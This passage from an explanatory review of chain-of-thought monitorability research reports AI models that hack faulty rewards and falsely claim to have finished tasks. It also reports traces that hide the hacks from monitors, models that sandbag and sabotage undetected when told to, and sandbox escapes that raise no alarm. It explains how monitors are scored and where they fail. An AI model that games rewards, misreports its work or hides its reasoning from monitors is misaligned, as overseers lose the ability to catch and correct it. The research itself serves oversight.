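*RAGEN-2* traces the collapse to prompts on which every attempt earns about the same reward. The advantages on those prompts carry almost no information about the task, but training still penalizes drift from the reference model and rewards varied output, regardless of whether the trace suits the problem. To test this explanation, the researchers sorted prompts by how much their rewards varied and trained separate models on each quarter. Training on the quarter with the most variation gave 21.1 percent success and a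 mutual-information score of 0.95, compared with 11.0 percent and 0.73 for the quarter with the least.

Dropping prompts with little variation helped in most settings. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, it raised Sokoban success from 12.9 to 28.9 percent. It sometimes hurt, particularly when all the prompts had similar variation, which left little basis for choosing among them.

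Both studies subtracted 0.1 from the reward when a response lacked the required structure, so neither tested a pure outcome reward. The penalty favored responses that kept the reasoning section, whether or not its contents were specific to the problem. This may be why so many traces became short templates instead of disappearing.

### Traces that are hard to read

An outcome reward doesn't require readable text, as the mixed languages in DeepSeek's experiment showed. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI list several ways a trace could drift from ordinary language. A model with a limited number of tokens benefits from compressing its reasoning, and random variation in training could slowly change its wording. They also cite published examples of traces with odd grammar and tokens.

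Strange wording matters for oversight only if it hides something a reader needs. Emmons and colleagues therefore grade *coverage* as well as legibility. A trace has full coverage if it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. The frontier models they tested scored highly on both, but the researchers say the method doesn't replace tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

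Even a readable trace with good coverage may not show the reasoning the model relied on. The loan officer's traces were clear, and a person could reach the recommendation from them, but they never revealed the rule. Researchers have to test directly whether traces reveal a particular behaviour.

### Scoring a monitor

A monitor for this kind of test is usually another language model. It reads a trace and decides whether it shows a certain behaviour, such as cheating. It can fail by missing cases or by raising false alarms, so Guan and colleagues multiply two rates:

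$$\text{monitorability} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of traces with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of traces without it that the monitor does not flag. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that flags 80 of 100 cheating attempts and 10 of 100 honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

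The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, which makes it useful for comparing models. A monitor that correctly classifies 99 percent of cheating attempts and 99 percent of honest ones always scores 0.98. Its F1, the measure used to evaluate TRACE, is 0.99 if half the attempts are cheating but about 0.66 if 1 percent are, because half of the attempts it flags are then honest.

Guan and colleagues built three kinds of test around this score.

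| Test | Set-up | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Researchers change the prompt, perhaps by adding a hint, and see whether the answers change | Evidence that the change influenced the answer |
| Process | A model solves a problem that has only a few known solution methods | One of those methods |
| Outcome property | A model's result reveals the behaviour, for example by passing the tests on an impossible coding task | Evidence of that behaviour |

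Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model may choose the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. Suppose a model guessing among four options picks a particular answer 25 percent of the time, but 85 percent of the time when the prompt hints at it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71 percent of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags at least 71 percent of those answers therefore gets a true positive rate (TPR) of 100 percent.

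Process tests have no clear negative cases, since a model can use the right method and still make an arithmetic mistake. For these tests, Guan and colleagues set the true negative rate to 1 and count only correct solutions.

### Large training runs at OpenAI

Their results, published in December 2025, are the best evidence that ungraded traces can remain informative. The monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, did much better when it saw only the trace than when it saw only the model's actions and final answer. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, so developers can raise the monitorability score by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model has about the same ability in this setup but costs more to run.

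Guan and colleagues also tested versions of two frontier models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, saved at different points in reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it doesn't directly reward the style or content of traces during this training. In both runs, the average score rose early and then mostly held steady, though it dropped considerably in the middle of the Codex Max run. The score tended to rise and fall with the length of the traces. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning at this scale didn't materially reduce monitorability.

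They caution that this covers only two runs. The average also obscures declines in o3's scores on three of the simpler intervention tests. Two of these scores probably fell because the model had come to write less on those questions. In the third test, the model had almost stopped showing the behaviour, which made the score unreliable.

The results were generally good except on one outcome test. In this test, the model's tools fail or the prompt leaves out necessary information, and the model may falsely say that it finished the task. Monitors often missed these false claims. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a lie is too simple to need any written reasoning.

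### A faulty reward for the answer

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied what happens when the reward for the answer is wrong. They trained two copies of each model on the same prompts. One copy was rewarded for following the instructions in the prompt, and the other for different behaviour. Neither reward scored the content of the trace, and nothing in the prompts pointed to the faulty reward.

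They did this for three tasks, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano. The table shows how often the copies given the faulty reward hacked it by the end of training.

| Task | Instruction | What the faulty reward favoured | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% for all three models |
| Judging | Compare two responses fairly | Giving about 90 percent of the preference to Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude | 93–100% |
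| Coding | Write code that passes every test | Passing at least one test but not all | 59–67% |

The average hack rate was 87 percent. The copies with the correct reward averaged 5 percent, all of it from coding, where code with an honest mistake can also pass some tests and fail others.

GPT-5.6 Luna then read the instructions and the trace, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing some other aim. It flagged only 18 percent of the hacked attempts. Yan and Hewitt calculated two scores, which averaged 0.13 for detecting hacked answers and 0.17 for detecting which copies had trained on the faulty reward. Both are below the 0.25 expected from a coin flip, but the monitor wasn't judging at random. It missed most hacks and seldom raised false alarms, and multiplying the two rates gives a low score when either one is low.

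In the length task, the traces mostly discussed staying within the limit, while the answers could be three times too long. In coding, some training runs produced traces as short as "Output code". In others, the traces still included a draft of the solution, so the monitor could find the bug. A more capable monitor helped only when the trace contained this kind of evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna beat the weaker GPT-4.1 mini on length and coding but found no more of the biased judgements, because those traces rarely mentioned favouring one company's model.

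The length traces did affect the answers, however. When Yan and Hewitt gave them to the original, untrained models, those models exceeded the limit 85 to 93 percent of the time. The limit was high enough that they would rarely have exceeded it otherwise. The traces listed so many topics to cover that the answers ran long. As with the loan officer, the text helped produce the behaviour without stating the aim.

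### Putting the reward into words

Yan and Hewitt noticed that the models mostly wrote about what was in their prompts. Their remedy, *reward description training*, adds a description of the reward to the prompt. The developer doesn't need to know in advance what is wrong with the reward, because a language model infers the description from an ordinary training run:

1. During that run, save answers to 50 held-out prompts every ten steps, along with their rewards.
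2. Pick the five prompts whose rewards varied most, and have a language model propose eight descriptions of what earned a high reward.
3. Put each description in front of the untrained model and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Train again from the start, showing the description to half the attempts at each prompt.
5. Update the model as if none of the attempts had seen it, so that the model learns to bring up the reward without a reminder.

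Only half the attempts are given the description. If all of them were, nearly every trace would mention it, and training can't reinforce something that every attempt in a group does.

The monitor's TPR rose from 0.18 to 0.85. Traces now included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The average scores rose by 24 and 42 points on a 100-point scale, but the gains varied by task. These are averages over the three models:

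| Task | Detecting hacked answers: before | After | Detecting the faulty reward: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The two coding scores differ because of how Yan and Hewitt defined a hack. A model that tried to write faulty code sometimes failed every test, which earned no reward and so didn't count as hacking. When the trace revealed the attempt and the monitor flagged it, the flag counted as a false alarm in the score for hacked answers.

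Other false alarms were genuine errors. The correct judging reward was described in one case as favouring a tie whatever the quality of the responses, which made properly trained models look suspicious. Some descriptions were also wrong. The correct coding reward only ran tests, but it was described in one case as favouring code that resembled a reference solution. A model trained with that description could learn to state a motive it doesn't have.

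The method makes hacking easier to see but doesn't prevent it. The average hack rate fell only from 87 to 79 percent, mostly because gpt-oss-120b hacked the length task much less often after the second run. A developer who reads in the description that the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini" may not need the second run, since the obvious next step is to correct the reward. In a large collection of tasks, though, developers may not be able to read and act on every description.

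### Why the results differ

Monitorability held up in OpenAI's runs but was very low in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, although both left the trace unscored. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) gives a general reason why either can happen. Producing an answer that earns reward is a different task from predicting a property of that answer from the trace, so training on the reward preserves the information a monitor needs only if that information also helps earn the reward.

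One likely difference is the quality of the reward. Yan and Hewitt trained each model on a single reward that was wrong on every prompt. A frontier run covers many kinds of task, and if most of its rewards are accurate, honest discussion of the stated task usually accompanies success. Some rewards are probably faulty, but an average over a broad set of tests could easily miss a behaviour the model learned from a few faulty ones.

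The tasks also differ in how much written reasoning they need. A model can easily write too much, prefer Gemini or leave in a bug without a plan, just as it can approve Canadians without one. OpenAI's process tests use mathematics and physics problems that require particular theorems, so a correct solution is likely to show them. The false claims of having finished a task support this explanation, because they were simple and monitors often missed them in OpenAI's models.

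Prompts may matter as well. In an intervention test, the prompt contains the hint, and a monitor can succeed by detecting that the trace repeats it. An impossible coding task also gives the model something to write about, since it has to recognise that it can't solve the task honestly. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the model learned the hack from rewards alone, and the prompt directed its attention to the opposite behaviour.

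Yan and Hewitt tested whether that contradiction caused the problem by removing the word limit from the prompt and training the models on the length task again. The score for hacked answers fell from 0.31 to 0.15 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.08 to 0.05 for Nemotron, but rose from 0.23 to 0.37 for gpt-oss-120b, which listed more topics in its traces. A trace can therefore be uninformative even if the prompt doesn't contradict the reward.

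Models sometimes describe in their traces how they exploit a faulty reward. Arditi and colleagues cite work in which advanced reasoning models learned complex ways to cheat on coding tasks and usually wrote about them in their traces. Those hacks probably took more planning than exceeding a word limit. Yan and Hewitt didn't test a hack that needs long written reasoning, so their results can't show how much of the omission was due to the faulty reward and how much to the hack being easy.

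## Does grading the reasoning hide misconduct from monitors?

A developer who finds that a model admits to cheating in its traces might want to penalise those admissions with a process reward. OpenAI reported in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its trace can remove the signs of misconduct from the trace while the misconduct continues. A trace is *obfuscated* if it no longer shows a behaviour that still occurs.

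Obfuscation is a more serious problem than padding because an obfuscated trace can look just like an honest one and so loses its value as evidence. A padded trace wastes tokens, but if the model also wrote that it was cheating, a monitor can still find that sentence.

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 attempts, and a monitor with no false alarms catches 80 of them by reading the traces. About 0.2 percent of the attempts that raise no alarm are then cheats. If training removes most admissions of cheating from the traces but the model cheats as often, and the monitor catches only 5, that share rises to about 0.95 percent, close to the 1 percent with no monitor. Alarms also fall from 80 to 5, as they would if the model had nearly stopped cheating.

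A monitor that also sees the model's actions has other evidence to use. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that the danger is greater when the reasoning is the main clue. For example, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, its wrong answers may look like honest mistakes.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses a hacking incident in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

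### Accidental grading at Anthropic

Developers can also grade traces by accident. Frontier models train on many kinds of task, each with its own scoring code, and a mistake in any of that code can pass the trace to the verifier. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed several such cases in 2026. The first review, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), covers the Claude models.

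| Models | Cause | Training episodes affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Unclear priorities about whether to keep traces out of the reward | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error, mostly near the end of training | Less than 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A separate technical error | About 8% |

When scoring code receives a trace, the trace may not affect the score. A program that only runs tests on the model's code will give the same score whatever the trace contains, but a language model that grades the whole transcript might lower the score for an alarming remark. The 8 percent figure is therefore the share of episodes in which the scoring code received the trace, and the trace could have changed the reward in far fewer.

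Redwood Research suggests testing for this by changing only the trace in an attempt and checking whether the score changes. It also suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the verifier receives. If 8 percent of episodes expose the trace, the chance that none of the 100 examples would show the problem is about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have less than a 1 percent chance of finding the smaller error in Opus 4.6. Redwood roughly estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of work, and that building a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks.

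The review treats the accidents mainly as a sign of poor process. Anthropic's safety case for Mythos didn't depend much on reading its traces, but Redwood warns that similar mistakes could be catastrophic with more powerful models, especially if AI systems do much of the development work.

It is unclear how much the accidents changed the traces. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the review, thinks Claude models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He suspects training largely caused this, but not mainly through the accidents. In his view, Claude doesn't sharply separate its trace from its answer and sometimes reasons in the answer, so rewards for the answer also shape how it writes its traces. This is his guess, not an experimental result.

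### Accidental grading at OpenAI

The same review praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its reasoning traces out of the reward. OpenAI then disclosed that it had mistakenly given traces to language-model graders while training several of its models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found the cases by scanning earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect such errors.

OpenAI investigated the effects and let Redwood staff comment on a draft of its findings. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI that the accident probably did little damage. ("RL" is reinforcement learning.) OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence:

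- Graders that saw the traces gave much the same scores as graders that didn't.
- The models' monitorability score, the measure from Guan and colleagues that combines catches and false alarms, stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score. It didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

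Because the grader scores were stable, the traces can't have had a large effect on the reward. If graders had often punished models for what they wrote in them, the two sets of scores would have differed noticeably. The monitorability score was also stable, meaning that monitors could detect the behaviours in OpenAI's tests about as well as before, so a broad loss of information is unlikely.

### How a rare effect could escape both tests

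Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case that fits all this evidence. Suppose that in 0.1 percent of the attempts scored by an affected grader, the model's trace mentions that it wants power in ways its developers would object to. The grader gives those attempts a worse score but ignores the trace in all the others. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so the share of all attempts with a changed reward is

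$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

This is 1.5 in 100,000, although the review prints a figure ten times larger.

A comparison of grader scores would probably miss this. Redwood notes that two graders that can't see the trace may disagree on perhaps 3 percent of attempts just because their prompts differ slightly. A change in one score out of 1,000 would be too small to detect against that noise. The monitorability score could miss it too, because the model might stop making the remark and write everything else as before.

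The model could still learn from such rare cases. Suppose that, under GRPO, 16 attempts at a prompt are equally good, but one contains the remark and loses its reward. That attempt gets an advantage of −3.87, which pushes the model strongly away from its text. The push is just as strong when the remark is rare, but it happens less often. In a run of 10 million attempts, it could happen about 150 times. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the real run was large enough for this to matter.

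OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this case was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood adds that the staff may have read enough traces to notice a remark that appears once in 1,000 attempts. They might not have noticed the loss of a rarer or less obvious one.

The review also covers a weaker but broader effect, in which seeing the trace changes the grader's verdict 1 percent of the time. Since the grader was used in 1.5 percent of attempts, the trace would change the verdict in 1.5 of every 10,000 attempts. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, so the effect could equal training on 1.5 billion tokens with a reward that depended only on the trace. That may be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training harms monitorability. The estimate assumes that weak pressure over many attempts changes a model as much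 as strong pressure over proportionally fewer.

OpenAI ran its own experiments on how much grading it takes to change a trace. All but one of them applied grading pressure to more samples than the accidental grading did in any released model. Redwood Research finds this evidence convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident a trace sounds. It is less sure about rare remarks on a model's aims, which may respond to training at a different rate.

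The reviewer says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the accident raised. He estimates a roughly 3 percent chance that the training taught the models to leave out misaligned goals or similar signs of trouble. Even if it did, a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, since the trace would show the model working towards them. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that a model had bad aims, and later models trained on its outputs could learn to leave out the same signs.

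This assessment relies partly on trusting OpenAI. According to the review, the published material wouldn't convince readers who assumed that OpenAI had chosen its evidence to reassure them.

### A decline that grading may not explain

Traces became less informative in 2026 even where there was no sign that anyone had graded them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its trace better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's system card, a technical safety document, calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The decrease also appeared when the monitor could see Astra's actions as well as its trace.

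When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, so it thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules in OpenAI's tests, so its lower monitorability didn't come with more misconduct there.

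Korbak and colleagues note that models write down some reasoning because they need to and some only because they tend to. Redwood thinks grading traces mostly changes the tendency. As models become more capable, they can lose the need to write their reasoning down, even without grading.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found strong evidence of the second change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers had expected. The findings come from pre-release tests of models, and AISI summarises them in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

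One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. A monitor can't read working that the model never wrote, so a model that can solve harder problems this way has more room to plan something unseen. But the test covers only mathematics, and a model may be better at solving mathematics problems internally than at planning data theft.

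Another AISI test had models try to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach and do. The monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 percent of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused in 64 percent of all test runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The results show that monitoring actions can't always make up for a poor trace. They don't show that the traces had become less honest, because the monitor didn't read them.

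### Pretraining and architecture

A developer can weaken monitorability before reinforcement learning starts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a trace, and how well it can control its trace when asked. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it is usually measured by *perplexity*, which is lower when the model predicts better. As pretraining improved, models could do more without a trace. Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its trace.

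The study calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with pretraining and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

Architecture matters because it determines how much a model can compute between tokens. A *looped* language model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) ran the Ouro models with different numbers of loops and measured their monitorability on eight tasks. Monitorability tended to fall as the number of loops rose, although the traces stayed about the same length on most tasks. Changes in length didn't significantly correlate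 with changes in monitorability, and poorer task performance didn't explain the decline. Differences in how developers had graded the traces can't explain it either, because the experiment compared each model with itself at different numbers of loops.

According to Davies and Bearman, the press has reported that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design, but OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. OpenAI staff attribute Astra's decline to its greater intelligence, not to its architecture or direct pressure on its traces. Comparing Astra with Sol can't settle the question, because their training may differ in several ways.

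### Can models control what they write?

Even if a model needs a trace, it might be able to keep the incriminating parts out. Researchers estimate this ability, called *controllability*, by giving a model instructions about its trace, such as to avoid a certain word or use only lowercase letters. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that 13 reasoning models, tested on more than 13,000 tasks, followed such instructions in between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of traces. Often a model noted in its trace that it was breaking the instruction and then continued to break it.

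Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold as one small model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, went through reinforcement learning. But the November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control, so its effect probably depends on the model and the training.

By September, results for OpenAI's own models had changed. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1 percent of the time. AISI likewise found that recent models were better at omitting specified content, though they struggled to do so in traces tens of thousands of words long. AISI explicitly instructed the models to omit the content, so its tests don't measure how often models do this on their own.

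The low scores in March may partly reflect how traces begin. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B started its traces with "Okay" more than 99 percent of the time, even when told to write in capitals or in Spanish. After its usual opening, the model tended to continue in its usual way. Banning "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word raised average compliance from 7.8 to 25.4 percent, and adding an example of a compliant trace to the prompt raised it to 49.0 percent. The model therefore had much more control than a plain test would suggest.

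These changes mostly helped models add text or change its style. They had less consistent effects on models' ability to leave things out, which a model would need to conceal misconduct. Across twelve models, those that were good at adding and restyling text were often slightly worse at leaving things out.

Models that could add or restyle text tended to be easier to monitor, while models that could leave things out were often harder to monitor. An average controllability score can therefore rise without much change in the ability to leave things out, which matters most. Van Deventer and colleagues recommend reporting the two abilities separately. Their evidence on leaving things out comes from only two tasks, avoiding first-person expressions and omitting a given word, and neither is much like hiding a plan.

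### What each reward gives a model reason to leave out

Controllability tests measure what a model can leave out of its reasoning when told to. Training can also encourage such omissions, depending on what the reward favours.

| What the process reward favours | What a model has reason to leave out |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | No particular content, though it may stop early to be sure of closing the tags |
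| Sound steps | Mistakes, dead ends and admissions of guessing |
| Innocent-looking content | Anything the verifier treats as a sign of misconduct |

This comparison is an inference from how the rewards work, not the result of an experiment on all three.

A tag check gives the same score to "I'll use the leaked answer" as to an honest derivation, so it doesn't directly reward a trace for disclosing more or less. It could still strengthen a habit of disclosing less, along with tidy formatting.

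Rewarding sound steps often encourages a model to show its real reasoning, because when the model needs its written working, sound steps also help it earn the reward for the answer. The two rewards can diverge when the model guesses. Suppose one attempt at the pens problem says "I can't work this out, so I'll guess 69", and another invents a reason for 69. A PRM might score the invented reason higher, although the admission would be far more useful to a monitor. Training could then teach the model to stop admitting that it guesses. A PRM that reliably detects invented reasons would reduce this risk.

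The risk is greatest when the reward favours innocent-looking content, because such a reward penalises what the model writes about its behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising specific content in a trace can push a model to hide bad intentions instead of changing what it does. The general finding of OpenAI's 2025 research directly supports this warning.

A rubric can combine all of these pressures by requiring a clear structure, a valid argument and a concern for safety. If the verifier gives credit for just mentioning a safety concern, training rewards the model for adding reassuring text as well as for removing alarming text.

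*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* tests a more general version of this idea, using a framework for how a reward for the trace interacts with the reward for the output. If writing a high-scoring trace requires computation that also helps the model produce a correct output, training should keep the trace informative. The researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on two tasks, one involving hidden flaws in code and the other tracking a series of coin flips. The framework's classification of the pairs predicted how monitorable the traces would be. This supports looking at what each reward favours instead of treating every process reward as equally dangerous, but two simple tasks can't show which rewards would be safe in a frontier training run.

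### Leaving traces ungraded

OpenAI responded to its 2025 findings by leaving traces out of the reward. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's recommendation against applying "strong optimization pressure directly" to the traces of frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged that such pressure may improve performance in the short run. In March 2026, it reaffirmed a commitment not to apply this pressure to its own frontier models.

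To follow this policy, developers have to remove the trace from whatever the verifier receives, and the accidents at both companies show that stating the policy doesn't guarantee this. Automatic checks on the scoring code can catch mistakes that a person would miss. The policy also prevents developers from directly correcting bad reasoning, including the miracle steps and shortcuts that process rewards can reduce.

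Redwood Research warns that leaving traces ungraded may not be enough. It thinks two other effects could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI:

- A reward for the answer can change the trace as well, because one model writes both. If training teaches the model not to mention something in its answers, it may stop mentioning it in its traces.
- Developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones. A new model can then inherit uninformative traces even if nobody grades its own.

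For this reason, Redwood says companies and campaigners shouldn't focus too much on preventing direct training on traces. A reader of the review adds that training on example traces could be harmful even if the examples come from a monitorable model, because the new model might learn that traces should look presentable and become less likely to write down reasoning that doesn't. The reader is unsure how much this matters in practice.

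An experiment by Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at AISI, suggests another way training might hide misconduct from monitors. They told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so during reinforcement learning anyway. The traces didn't match the model's actions in a run with a penalty for drifting from the original model, but they did in a run without it. The penalty applies to every token, so it may have kept the trace close to what a well-behaved model would write while the reward changed the model's actions. This explanation is only a possibility, since the comparison involves just two runs. But many training methods have such a penalty, including the usual form of GRPO, and developers may not think of it as a way of grading traces.

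*Monitorability Is Trainable* adds two more causes, compressing traces and training on synthetic documents whose content carries over into a model's behaviour. A company that never grades traces could still put pressure on them through selection, by repeatedly changing its training until the monitor stops raising alarms. In its review of the Anthropic accidents, Redwood warns that selecting against visible reward hacking may favour models whose hacking is harder to see.

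The policy also does nothing about capabilities gained in pretraining or through architecture. A model that can complete a harmful task without written reasoning can leave that reasoning out, however carefully the developer protected its traces. OpenAI has therefore added other sources of evidence. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with probes of the model's activations, then uses a model to review behaviour and an agent to investigate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise recommends trace monitoring as one safeguard among several in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

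Outsiders have little means of checking how well any of this works. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw traces and relevant details of the architecture
- how legible the traces are
- how faithful they are
- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor
- how much the traces improve on monitoring actions alone

They audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none had reported all five, although at least one developer had reported each. The developers mostly test their own models with private methods, so their results are hard to compare or reproduce. Disclosure also doesn't necessarily prevent a decline in monitorability. OpenAI, for example, reported that Astra was less monitorable and released it anyway.

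## Can training reward reasoning that does real work?

Leaving reasoning traces ungraded protects them as evidence of how a model reasons, but it removes a way to correct bad reasoning. Some researchers still reward the reasoning process but try to tie the reward to what a trace contributes to the answer, so that a trace isn't rewarded just for looking careful.

### Paying for the trace only when the answer is right

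One safeguard is to make the score for the trace depend on the answer. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, did this for programming problems with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{answer}} \times R_{\text{trace}}$$

The first two terms are each 1 or 0, and $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 only if the code passes every test. $R_{\text{trace}}$ is a score between 0 and 1 from a model that reads the trace. If the code fails any test, the trace gets no reward.

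Take four attempts with the right format, two of which pass the tests. In each pair, one trace is plain and scores 0.4. The other is elegantly written, lists checks that the model never carried out, and scores 0.9. These are the advantages under three rewards:

| Attempt | Answer alone | Answer plus trace | Trace counts only if the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | +1 | +0.45 | +0.68 |
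| Right, elegant | +1 | +1.34 | +1.27 |
| Wrong, elegant | −1 | −0.45 | −0.98 |
| Wrong, plain | −1 | −1.34 | −0.98 |

Adding the two scores lets elegant writing make up for much of the penalty for a wrong answer. The gate removes that gain but still gives the decorated right answer almost twice the advantage of the plain one. Decoration helps most when all four attempts are right. If one scores 0.9 for its trace and the others 0.4, its advantage is +1.73 and theirs is −0.58, whereas an outcome reward would give them all zero. Fan and colleagues count this as a strength because the model keeps learning from problems it always solves, but it is an improvement only if the trace scores are good.

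The scoring model was trained on traces from a larger model, which wrote one for each problem, then an improved version and a deliberately damaged one. The scoring model learned to prefer the better trace in each pair. It was then tested on 187 pairs of ordinary traces, each with a sound trace from working code and a flawed one from failing code. It picked the sound trace 58.3 percent of the time, the same as GPT-4-Turbo and not far above chance.

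Training still raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average on coding benchmarks, from 50.4 percent to 54.9 percent with rewards for answers and format, and to 57.4 percent with the gated trace score. In mathematics, the gated reward raised another model's average from 48.0 to 51.5 percent, though its MATH-500 score didn't change and the AIME gain was two problems out of 30. The students who tried a similar gate on Countdown had found it worse than rewarding answers alone, so gating doesn't always improve results.

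Fan and colleagues also tried a softer gate that rewarded the trace in proportion to the share of tests passed. It did consistently worse over the first 500 training steps. They attribute this to the model exploiting the trace score on faulty code. That explanation fits the result, but lower accuracy alone can't show what the model exploited.

### Scoring a step by what it makes possible

Even a reliable score for correctness would not measure whether a step contributes anything. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded small models for each sentence that agreed with a source text, and the models learned to write correct sentences that added no information. The paper addressed this by penalizing any correct sentence too similar to an earlier one. A new but irrelevant fact would presumably still earn the reward.

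A more direct measure is how much a step changes the chance of success, which Bachmann and colleagues used to study finished traces. *PRInTS* (2025) uses this measure to train a process reward model, estimating the change from many continuations generated before and after each step. A step that repeats earlier work therefore gets almost no credit. An earlier method by Setlur and colleagues, summarised in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), sums two terms: the chance that the model in training will succeed from that step, and how much the step improves a second model's chance of success.

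All those continuations are expensive. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *P2S*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, use the model's own probabilities instead:

1. Show the model the question and the correct answer, and have it write several reference traces.
2. Keep the reference trace that makes the correct answer most probable.
3. Cut each new attempt into pieces of equal length.
4. Score every piece but the last by how much the attempt so far raises the probability of some remaining part of the reference trace.
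5. Score the last piece by the probability of the correct answer.

With $q$ as the question, $p_i$ as the attempt up to piece $i$, and $s_t$ as the reference trace from point $t$ onwards, the score in step 4 is

$$r_i = \max_t \left[\log \pi(s_t \mid q, p_i) - \log \pi(s_t \mid q, p_{\text{masked}})\right]$$

The second term uses a masked version of the attempt, so a continuation gets little reward if it is likely regardless of what the model has written. If the attempt makes part of the reference eight times as probable, that part scores about 2.1.

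The formula therefore rewards most pieces for leading towards a reference trace, and only the last for leading to the answer. The reference may be a justification, because the model wrote it after seeing the answer. A model might also raise its score by imitating the reference's wording, since the formula requires only that one part of the reference become more likely.

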